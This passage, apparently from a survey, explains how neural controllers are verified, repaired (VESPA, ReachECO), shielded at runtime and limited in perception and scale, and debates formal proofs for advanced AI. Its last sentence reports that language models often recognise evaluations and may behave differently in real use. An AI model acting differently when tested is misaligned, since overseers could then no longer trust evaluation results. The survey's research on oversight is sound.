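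Retraining may also never produce a safe controller, since correcting one counterexample can create another. In five runs, Kresse and colleagues trained a cruise-control network for 200,000 more steps with a reward for keeping its distance. The driving reward fell substantially in some runs, and all five networks still caused collisions when the car started close to the point where it is too late to brake.

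VESPA makes retraining decision-tree controllers more systematic. Its verifier follows boxes of states forward until one violates the requirement. VESPA then uses the recorded actions to trace that box back, by 10 steps for the pole and by all 200 for the car in the valley, because training that starts after the violation would be useless. Half of the new training runs start in the regions it finds, and the other half start as usual so that the tree can still do its normal task. VESPA then verifies the new tree and discards it if it verifies less well than the old one.

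The researchers compared this with the same loop without the counterexample starts.

| | Original trees | Loop without counterexamples | VESPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in the valley: runs that ended with a full proof | – | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Car in the valley: average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |
| Pole: average number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 85.2 | at least 92.7 |
| Pole: average return (maximum 500) | 496 | 477 | 423 |

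On the car task, most of the success came from repeated training and checking, and the counterexamples added seven proofs. On the pole task, the counterexamples mainly saved time, since VESPA needed two rounds to reach a level the other loop reached after ten. VESPA never proved the pole safe for all 200 steps, and 40 of its 48 runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. The return may be lower because the new training runs stopped at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps.

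### Repairing only the states that fail

Kresse and colleagues' tool ReachECO patches learned controllers that run as Boolean circuits, much as chip designers make a late patch, called an engineering change order, to a finished circuit. In such a controller, thresholds on the sensor readings divide the states into cells, and each cell has one fixed action.

A failed check can be hard to fix because the action that needs changing may come long before the violation. Suppose a car closes on another at 10 m/s, chooses an action every 0.1 s and holds its speed at a gap of 10.5 m. The gap shrinks to 9.5 m, which is less than the 10 m the car needs to avoid a collision by braking fully. If it keeps holding its speed, it collides 1.05 s after the faulty decision and makes ten more decisions in that time. Changing any of those ten would be too late to prevent the collision. The states from which a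 violation is unavoidable are called the losing set.

ReachECO finds the action to change as follows.

1. It computes the reachable states forwards, one step at a time, as boxes. Each box lies in a single cell, so its action is known exactly. To save time, the tool merges boxes in the same cell.
2. It flags a box if the next movement could touch an unsafe state or end in a known part of the losing set. If merging was involved, it repeats the step without merging. If the failure disappears, it was a false alarm, and the tool stops merging at that point.
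3. For each remaining failure, it tries other actions from the same box. An action counts as a solution only if it is safe for every state in the box.
4. If no action works, it goes back one step and looks for a safe continuation that is one step longer. In the example, it goes back until it reaches the gap of 10.5 m, where full braking still works.
5. Several failures may call for different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver looks for one action per cell that resolves all of them and stays close to the original controller. If there is none, ReachECO goes further back.
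6. It changes those cells and resumes the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change could affect.

ReachECO also adds a box to the losing set if every action it may try from that box leads into the set. Later searches can then stop at that box.

Suppose the cart's circuit wrongly counted one 1 instead of three in its rightmost cell. It would command +0.25 there and push the cart off the track. To patch this, ReachECO would add an AND gate that detects the bit pattern 1, 1, 1 and a small memory that holds the correction, +2. The correction raises the count to 3 and changes the command to −0.75. For every other pattern the memory supplies zero, so the other cells behave as before.

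Kresse and colleagues prove that if ReachECO returns a controller, that controller is safe for every permitted starting state. The guarantee holds for a fixed number of steps, or indefinitely if the reachable set stops growing.

Kresse and colleagues also prove that the procedure always ends if the numbers of cells, actions and steps are finite and the constraint solver finds a solution whenever one exists. This is mainly because each new constraint rules out the controller that just failed, and only finitely many controllers are possible. The procedure may still end with "unknown". If it tries every action, it finds a repair whenever some controller with the same cells would pass the verifier's tests, but they call such a search "largely aspirational". In practice, the tool tries a short list of actions.

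Repairing five cruise controllers that had crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs made all five provably safe for unlimited time. The table compares the repairs with retraining.

| Method | Safety information supplied | Proved safe | States with a changed command | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Exact losing set | Yes | 8.2% | 2 s |
| ReachECO | Unsafe states, with full braking as the only alternative action | Yes | 12.6% | 19 s |
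| Retraining on failures, same kind of circuit | Exact losing set | Yes | 96.9% | 25 s |
| Retraining on failures, ReLU network | Exact losing set | Yes | 47.8% | 1,760 s |
| Retraining with a safety reward, ReLU network | Unsafe states | No | 41.4% | 47 s, without verification |

The fairest comparison is between the two kinds of circuit repair. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average command changed by 0.04 with ReachECO and by 0.32 with retraining. The result in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because someone who offers full braking as the only alternative already knows which action is safe. With eleven candidate actions and no indication of which were safe, the search became infeasible over the full range of distances.

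In the docking task, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that tightens as it approaches its target, and some runs take more than 850 steps. ReachECO certified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes each. One needed no changes and another needed changes in five cells. The third was unsafe in about a quarter of simulated runs and needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Its patch took about 6,400 extra lookup tables, three times as many as the controller's own two layers, so a small change in behaviour can still require a lot of hardware.

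A car that drives around obstacles completed 1,000 simulated runs without a collision, but the verifier reported a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated runs had almost never visited some of those cells. The reported collision may have been real but rare, or it may have been a false alarm. The repair works in either case, though it may have changed some harmless actions.

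All three plants have only two to four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main challenge. ReachECO suits a controller that is good except in a few places. VESPA can change the whole strategy, which may be necessary if a controller never reaches its goal, but a round of training is not guaranteed to help. The two papers use different test tasks, so their results don't show which method is better.

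### Narrowing the operating conditions

A team can also keep the controller unchanged and use it in fewer situations. The cart that must be within 0.08 of the centre after two steps fails if it starts beyond 0.889, but it meets the requirement if users release it only between −0.88 and 0.88. For the car in the valley, the verifier could prove the requirement for an average of 56% of the starting regions before any retraining, so a team could have used the original trees for starts in those regions.

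Excluding the conditions where the check fails is attractive if they are rare or easy to prevent. A starting position is easy to control, but speed is harder. Bak and Tran's proof for ACAS Xu, for example, covers only aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. A gust or a pilot can take an aircraft out of that range, so a monitor has to detect this and hand control to another system.

### Checking each action during operation

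As well as watching the operating limits, an onboard monitor can check every action before the machine carries it out, so even a controller that failed its proof may be usable. Zhu and colleagues' shield works this way, and the monitor formulas from the envelope method can be used to check the actions.

For small problems, a program can compute a shield in advance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to do this for robots in grid worlds. The program builds a model of the world, calculates the risk of every action in every state, and removes the actions whose risk exceeds a threshold such as 1%. In one task, where the robot could slip into lava, an unshielded robot learned to score reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training, while shielded robots rarely did. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated such shields mainly in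 small worlds with discrete states and actions.

For continuous plants, a safety filter can instead calculate the smallest correction that makes the action safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that this calculation may not finish in time. It also notes that the filter can switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe region, which wears out motors.

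When a check fails, the Simplex architecture switches to another controller instead of replacing a single action. It combines the unverified network, a simple backup controller with a safety proof, and a decision module that chooses between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

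The decision module must switch while the backup can still save the system. The next state must be recoverable, not just safe, meaning that the backup can keep the system safe forever from there. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule, in which the module switches as soon as the system is close enough to the edge of the recoverable region that it could leave in one step.

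In the example with two cars closing at 10 m/s, full braking is the backup and every gap above 10 m is recoverable. A module that checks only the current state must allow for the network accelerating, so it must switch to the backup at 12.05 m. A module that also checks the proposed action can let the network hold its speed down to 11 m.

Switching too early reduces performance because the backup is usually the worse controller. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a pole on a cart took almost three times as long to settle with the safe program alone as with the shielded network. The decision module switches earlier than necessary when the backup's proof covers only part of the region from which the backup can recover. Jäger and colleagues reduce this loss by keeping several backup controllers whose regions cover different situations. On a path-following robot, their decision module took 0.028 ms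 on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

A network can learn to work with its shield. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward dropped in some tasks when the researchers updated the shield, then recovered as the network adapted. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shielding did not reduce performance on its benchmarks when training data were plentiful, and improved it when data were scarce.

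The module also needs a rule for returning control to the network. In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) instead retrains the network after an unsafe command and switches back to it. The switch back needs a wider margin than the switch to the backup, because the two controllers could alternate rapidly if both switches happened at the same boundary.

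Many plants have no backup controller that has been proved safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that doesn't need one. At each step, an unproved backup controller produces a plan that begins with the network's command and ends in a safe state, such as a car parked at the roadside. A decision module checks the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan it stored. The system therefore always has a checked plan, provided it had one at the start. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, this method kept the aircraft 1,500 feet apart, while two of them collided under the neural networks alone.

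These guarantees assume that the decision module runs correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the complex controller, the backup controller and the decision module share a computer, a crash stops all three.

### What to recheck after an update

A repair or retraining invalidates some earlier results and leaves others intact.

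| What changed | What the team has to repeat | What stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | All proofs about the network, the closed-loop analysis, random test runs and the check of the deployed copy | The envelope's safety proof and the tests of the requirement |
| The plant or its model | The envelope's safety proof, the choice of ε, the closed-loop analysis, simulations and switching rules | The proof that the network stays within the old ε of its reference |
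| The permitted conditions, which are now narrower | Failure rates from random runs, because the distribution of starts has changed | Proofs that covered the wider range |
| The compiler or processor | The check of the deployed copy | Proofs about the trained network |

If the new plant model leads to a different envelope, the team also has to prove again that the network stays inside it.

Changing the weights takes the most work, but the old proof can speed up the new one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the way a verifier split the problem. To prove that the cart's next state is at most 0.4, the verifier first tried the whole track, failed, and then proved the two halves. If retraining changes the weight from 0.9 to 0.95, IVAN starts with the two halves and computes new bounds of 0.25 and 0, which takes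 two calculations instead of three.

The result is as reliable as a fresh proof, because IVAN recomputes every bound and reuses only the splits from the old proof. It also drops splits that helped little the first time. In one of Ugare and colleagues' examples, this reduced nine calculations to three. On average, IVAN was 3.8 times faster on ACAS Xu networks and 2.4 times faster on image classifiers. It requires both networks to have the same arrangement of neurons and works best when the weights have changed little.

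If the team keeps the network but narrows its operating conditions, and then retries a property that failed on the wider range, the verifier can reuse conclusions from the earlier check. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes how to record every combination of "on" and "off" neurons that the verifier has shown to contain no counterexample. A combination with no counterexample on the whole track cannot have one between −0.88 and 0.88, so the verifier skips it. This made sequences of related queries up to 1.9 times faster. The records depend on the network's exact weights, so retraining invalidates them.

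## Controllers that read camera images or have billions of parameters

The proofs described so far start from a set of permitted inputs, such as a range of gaps and speeds, and bound what a fairly small network does on those inputs. Many robots and vehicles now steer by camera, and nobody can write down which camera images are permitted. Some run networks with billions of parameters, for which the bounds become too loose or take too long to compute, even when the permitted inputs are clear.

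### An exact rule with no formula for its inputs

Boeing is developing an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. As *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains, a neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the line. A simple controller then uses the estimate to steer. Verification researchers often use a small version of TaxiNet that takes greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels.

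The requirement that the aircraft stay within 10 metres of the centre line is easy to state, but a verifier also needs a precondition on the network's inputs, which are 128 pixel values. With 256 shades of grey, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, nearly all of them noise. No known formula picks out the ones that show a runway from three metres left of the centre. A precondition that permits every image would not work either, because some noise images would almost certainly make the network output a position that is far off.

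Researchers often settle for checking a box around one photograph, meaning the set of images in which each pixel may be slightly lighter or darker than in the original. A verifier can handle such a box, but it contains many speckled images that no camera would produce. If the photograph shows a runway, the box also leaves out views of that runway at dusk or from a metre further left.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

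*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that learns to produce images like those in its training set. The GAN takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8, called latents, that account for differences between images taken from the same place. If the GAN's output feeds directly into TaxiNet, the two form a single network with four inputs, and a precondition is again a range for each input.

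They divided the positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the range of steering commands over all values of the latents. They could then analyze the aircraft's motion step by step, as they would for a controller that reads the aircraft's state directly.

This worked only after considerable simplification. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) points out that the original colour images measured 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, while the simplified images had 128. The first GAN, trained on images from a flight simulator, was also too complicated for the verifier, so the proof used a smaller network that imitated it. The proof therefore applies to images generated by the smaller network, not to images from the simulator or a real camera.

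Verifying the combined network is no longer the difficult part. The network became a benchmark in the yearly verification competition, where verifiers must determine whether the steering command stays close to a given linear formula. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025, five verifiers that aim for sound proofs each settled all 60 queries. The doubt is about the generator, because if it never produces glare, rain or another aircraft, the proof doesn't cover them. The generator may also produce images that no camera would take, which can cause false alarms. Because the latents have no physical meaning, nobody can tell which weather or lighting the box covers.

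*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses this last problem with a generator whose latents are physical quantities, such as lighting. A box of latents is therefore a range of conditions that people can name. The generator's images are also more accurate than a GAN's. On a similarity score where 1 means identical, it scored 0.904 on held-out taxiing images, against 0.849 for a GAN of the same size. On colour images of a road, it scored 0.823 against the GAN's 0.489, with less than a hundredth as many parameters.

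The verification method was tested on a car that must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a 32 by 32 pixel image, and another chooses how hard to brake, 20 times a second. The starting states, which cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s, are divided into 10,000 cells.

| Stand-in for the camera | Verified by | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Unsettled | GPU-hours |
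|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New generator, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Many cells contain a crash, but most of these crashes are unavoidable. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 m/s every second, so a car at 30 m/s needs about 57 metres to stop. Nearly a third of the starting states leave too little room for any controller to stop in time.

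More than half of the proofs on grey images came from working backwards from the collision, much as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu. Almost all the computing time went on cells that the earlier method had left unsettled. In the colour test, the analysis had not yet reached 1,822 of the 1,825 unsettled cells. That test also used a simpler distance estimator than the published benchmark. In ten GPU-hours, the method verified 120 cells with the simpler estimator and 10 with one of the published size. The larger estimator's average error, however, was less than half that of the simpler one.

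These proofs cover every image the generator can produce. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces, and that all their images came from a simulator. A high similarity score is evidence of a good match on average, but a verifier's result depends on the worst image.

### Bounding the perception error instead

A team can also leave images out of the proof and assume that the perception network's estimate is never wrong by more than some amount e. Suppose the cart's network receives the cart's position from a camera. An error of e in the position changes the command by at most e, so it has the same effect as the bounded pushes considered earlier. With e = 0.1, the cart stays on the track and ends up within about 0.143 of the centre. The proof holds for any camera and perception network whose error is never more than 0.1, but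 it doesn't show that a particular network meets this bound on every image.

Conformal prediction replaces this assumption with a statistical bound. The team measures the error on each of N test images and sorts the errors. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the N + 1 places in the order, so it is at most the k-th smallest measured error with probability at least k/(N + 1). With 999 test images, the next error is at most the 990th smallest with probability at least 99%.

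That isn't enough for a controller, because in a run of 200 images, two would exceed the bound on average. The team can instead record the largest error in each of 999 complete runs. The 990th smallest of these errors bounds the error throughout a new run with probability 99%. If that error is 0.1, the cart stays on the track for the whole run with at least that probability. The test runs must use the same controller as the new run, since the controller helps determine which images the camera records. The 99% is an average over conditions. If one run in a hundred takes place in fog, the system could fail in every foggy run and still meet the bound.

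The two approaches can be combined. In *Deterministic World Models for Closed-Loop Reachability Analysis of End-to-End Vision-Based Control* (2025), Geng and colleagues verify a system with a generator in place of the camera, then use conformal prediction to bound how far the real system's path deviates from the generated one. The other generator methods don't provide this bound, which holds with a specified probability, but only for conditions like those in the test runs.

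Conformal bounds also appear in general-purpose verifiers, where users can easily mistake them for proofs. The tool NNV has a conformal mode for large networks. In the 2025 competition, NNV reported that 190 of 200 properties of an image classifier held, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's answers were wrong. The conformal mode is the likely cause, though Kaulen and colleagues don't say which mode produced those answers. A property can hold for 99% of random images in a box and still fail for one that an adversary could construct or that could arise by chance. By 2026, a second tool, n2v, also offered conformal bounds.

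*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* models TaxiNet's mistakes as random events. It divides the aircraft's position into a few zones and uses test images to estimate how often the network reports each zone when the aircraft is in another. A program can then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. But the model treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones, whereas glare that causes a mistake in one image is probably still there in the next.

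| In place of the camera | What the result covers | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A generator | Every image the generator can produce | That the generator can produce every image the camera will take |
| An assumed error bound | Every run in which the estimate stays within the bound | That the estimate stays within it |
| A conformal error bound | A new run, with a stated probability | Anything about conditions that differ from the test runs |
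| Measured error rates | The probability of failure in the model | That the rates are right and that mistakes don't persist |

### What verifiers could settle by 2026

The size of a network matters as well as the kind of input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, again α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. The table shows the best tool's result on some of the benchmarks.

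| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Image generators joined to a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of image | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

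The number of parameters alone doesn't determine the difficulty. Verifiers settled nearly every query about the image generators, some of which are far larger than the classifiers. The number of inputs also matters, because a verifier can cut a box with five inputs into small pieces but can't do that with 3,072 pixels. The classifier results somewhat understate what verifiers can do, because the benchmark excludes queries that a basic method could prove.

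Most queries about images are also limited to whether the network gives the same label when every pixel changes by a small amount. Konstantin Kaulen tried to prove this for 60,000 cases, using classifiers trained to be easy to verify and a limit of 1,000 seconds per case. About 5% of the cases ran out of time, rising to 14% for one network. One of the better classifiers labelled 83.5% of images correctly, but the verifier could prove the label stable for only 66.0% when pixels changed by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255.

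The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters. Some of its 18 queries change only one pixel. The transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much smaller. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the two in the 2025 benchmark had two or three layers and around 70,000 parameters, and they labelled only about 60% of images correctly.

Verifiers can so far prove only narrow statements about language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves facts about what the first two of GPT-2's twelve layers attend to when a sample input changes slightly. GPT-2 is a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks, so they often return "unknown".

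Text also has no small box of inputs that covers normal use. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or parts of words), so there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all. A proof is feasible only if a compact rule, such as a fixed command format, describes the permitted texts and the verifier can check many of them at once.

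### Robot policies built on vision-language models

Some robot controllers both read camera images and have billions of parameters. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction in ordinary words and outputs the movements of a robot arm. OpenVLA, which Kim, Pertsch and colleagues published in 2024, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG16 and half a million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Nobody appears to have proved a closed-loop safety property for a policy of this kind. Manganaris and colleagues observe that the complexity that makes such robots useful in homes and hospitals also makes it hard to gain confidence in them.

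Developers mostly test these controllers on simulated tasks. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), Li, Hsu and colleagues built simulated copies of real robot set-ups and found that policies that did better in simulation also tended to do better on the real robots. But a policy with a high score can still fail when the task changes slightly. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues made modest changes to a popular set of simulated tasks, such as moving the camera or the arm's starting position, and success rates fell from 95% to below 30%.

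The statistical bound from random runs applies to a policy of any size, but real trials are slow. Fifty trials without a failure support an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate. To lower that bound to 0.1%, a team would need 3,000 trials without a failure, or 250 hours at five minutes each, for every new version of the policy.

Other checks run while the robot works. In *SAFE* (2025), Gu, Ju and colleagues trained a small detector that reads a policy's internal signals and estimates whether the current task is about to fail. They use conformal prediction to decide when it should raise an alarm. A shield or a backup controller, as used for smaller policies, could also override dangerous movements. But a shield needs the positions of the robot and the people around it. If these come from a camera, the shield's guarantee again depends on an unproved perception system.

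### The dispute over proofs for advanced AI

Some researchers want to extend formal proof well beyond controllers. In *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose using AI to extract what a trained network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program, which would run in place of the network. AI would also write a proof that the program meets a safety specification, and a short, trusted program would check the proof. People wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

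The extraction step works on a small scale. Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, built a tool that turns small recurrent networks into Python code (*Opening the AI Black Box*, 2024). It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks that have short exact solutions, such as adding binary numbers. It is far from clear that a program short enough to analyse could capture what a language model has learned. Even the decision trees extracted from small control policies can have thousands of nodes.

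Andrew Dickson's objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) would apply even if extraction worked perfectly. A proof is about symbols, so it holds for the physical world only if the symbols describe the world accurately. To prove that a machine that makes DNA to order never produces anything harmful, somebody would have to define harm and model what any DNA sequence could do in a human body. Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model this way, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, who favour formal methods, also list modelling the environment and writing the specification among the main challenges. TaxiNet has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the rule about the aircraft's position is exact but nobody has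 a proven model of the camera's images.

One reply from supporters, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), makes the model of the world an explicit part of the guarantee, alongside the specification and the verifier. The model doesn't have to be exact. It can include uncertainty, or allow for more behaviour than the real world shows, as the highway envelope does when it lets the other car brake at any time. This works well for braking distances, but for an AI system that talks to people and writes software, a model broad enough to cover every possible consequence might rule out almost every action.

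Another reply is to begin with narrow targets. In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest work on secure hardware and software, where people can write exact specifications. Dickson's objection has much less force there. Such proofs would limit what an AI system can break into, but they would not show that the system itself is safe.

Supporters also expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and there is now some evidence for this. Two researchers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition, over two months. It settled 3,108 queries, 56 fewer than the winner, and Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for it. But the competition supplied the specifications, and other tools could expose a wrong verdict by finding a counterexample. There is no comparable check for a specification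 that leaves out something people care about. Making proofs easier to produce therefore answers the complaint about labour but does not address Dickson's main point.

Both sides can appeal to chip design. Intel's engineers reported in 2009 that formal proof had replaced most simulation-based testing for the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out calculations (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation*). Formal proof therefore succeeded on a complicated commercial product. But engineers still rely on simulation to check that a whole processor works correctly with its memory and software, even though chip designers write their own specifications, each instruction has an exact definition, and the inputs are only ones and zeros. A proof for a general AI system acting in the open world therefore looks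 a long way off, and much of the evidence about such a system will have to come from simulation. For language models, that evidence is weaker than it is for chips, because the models can often recognise that they are being tested (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025) and may behave differently in real use.
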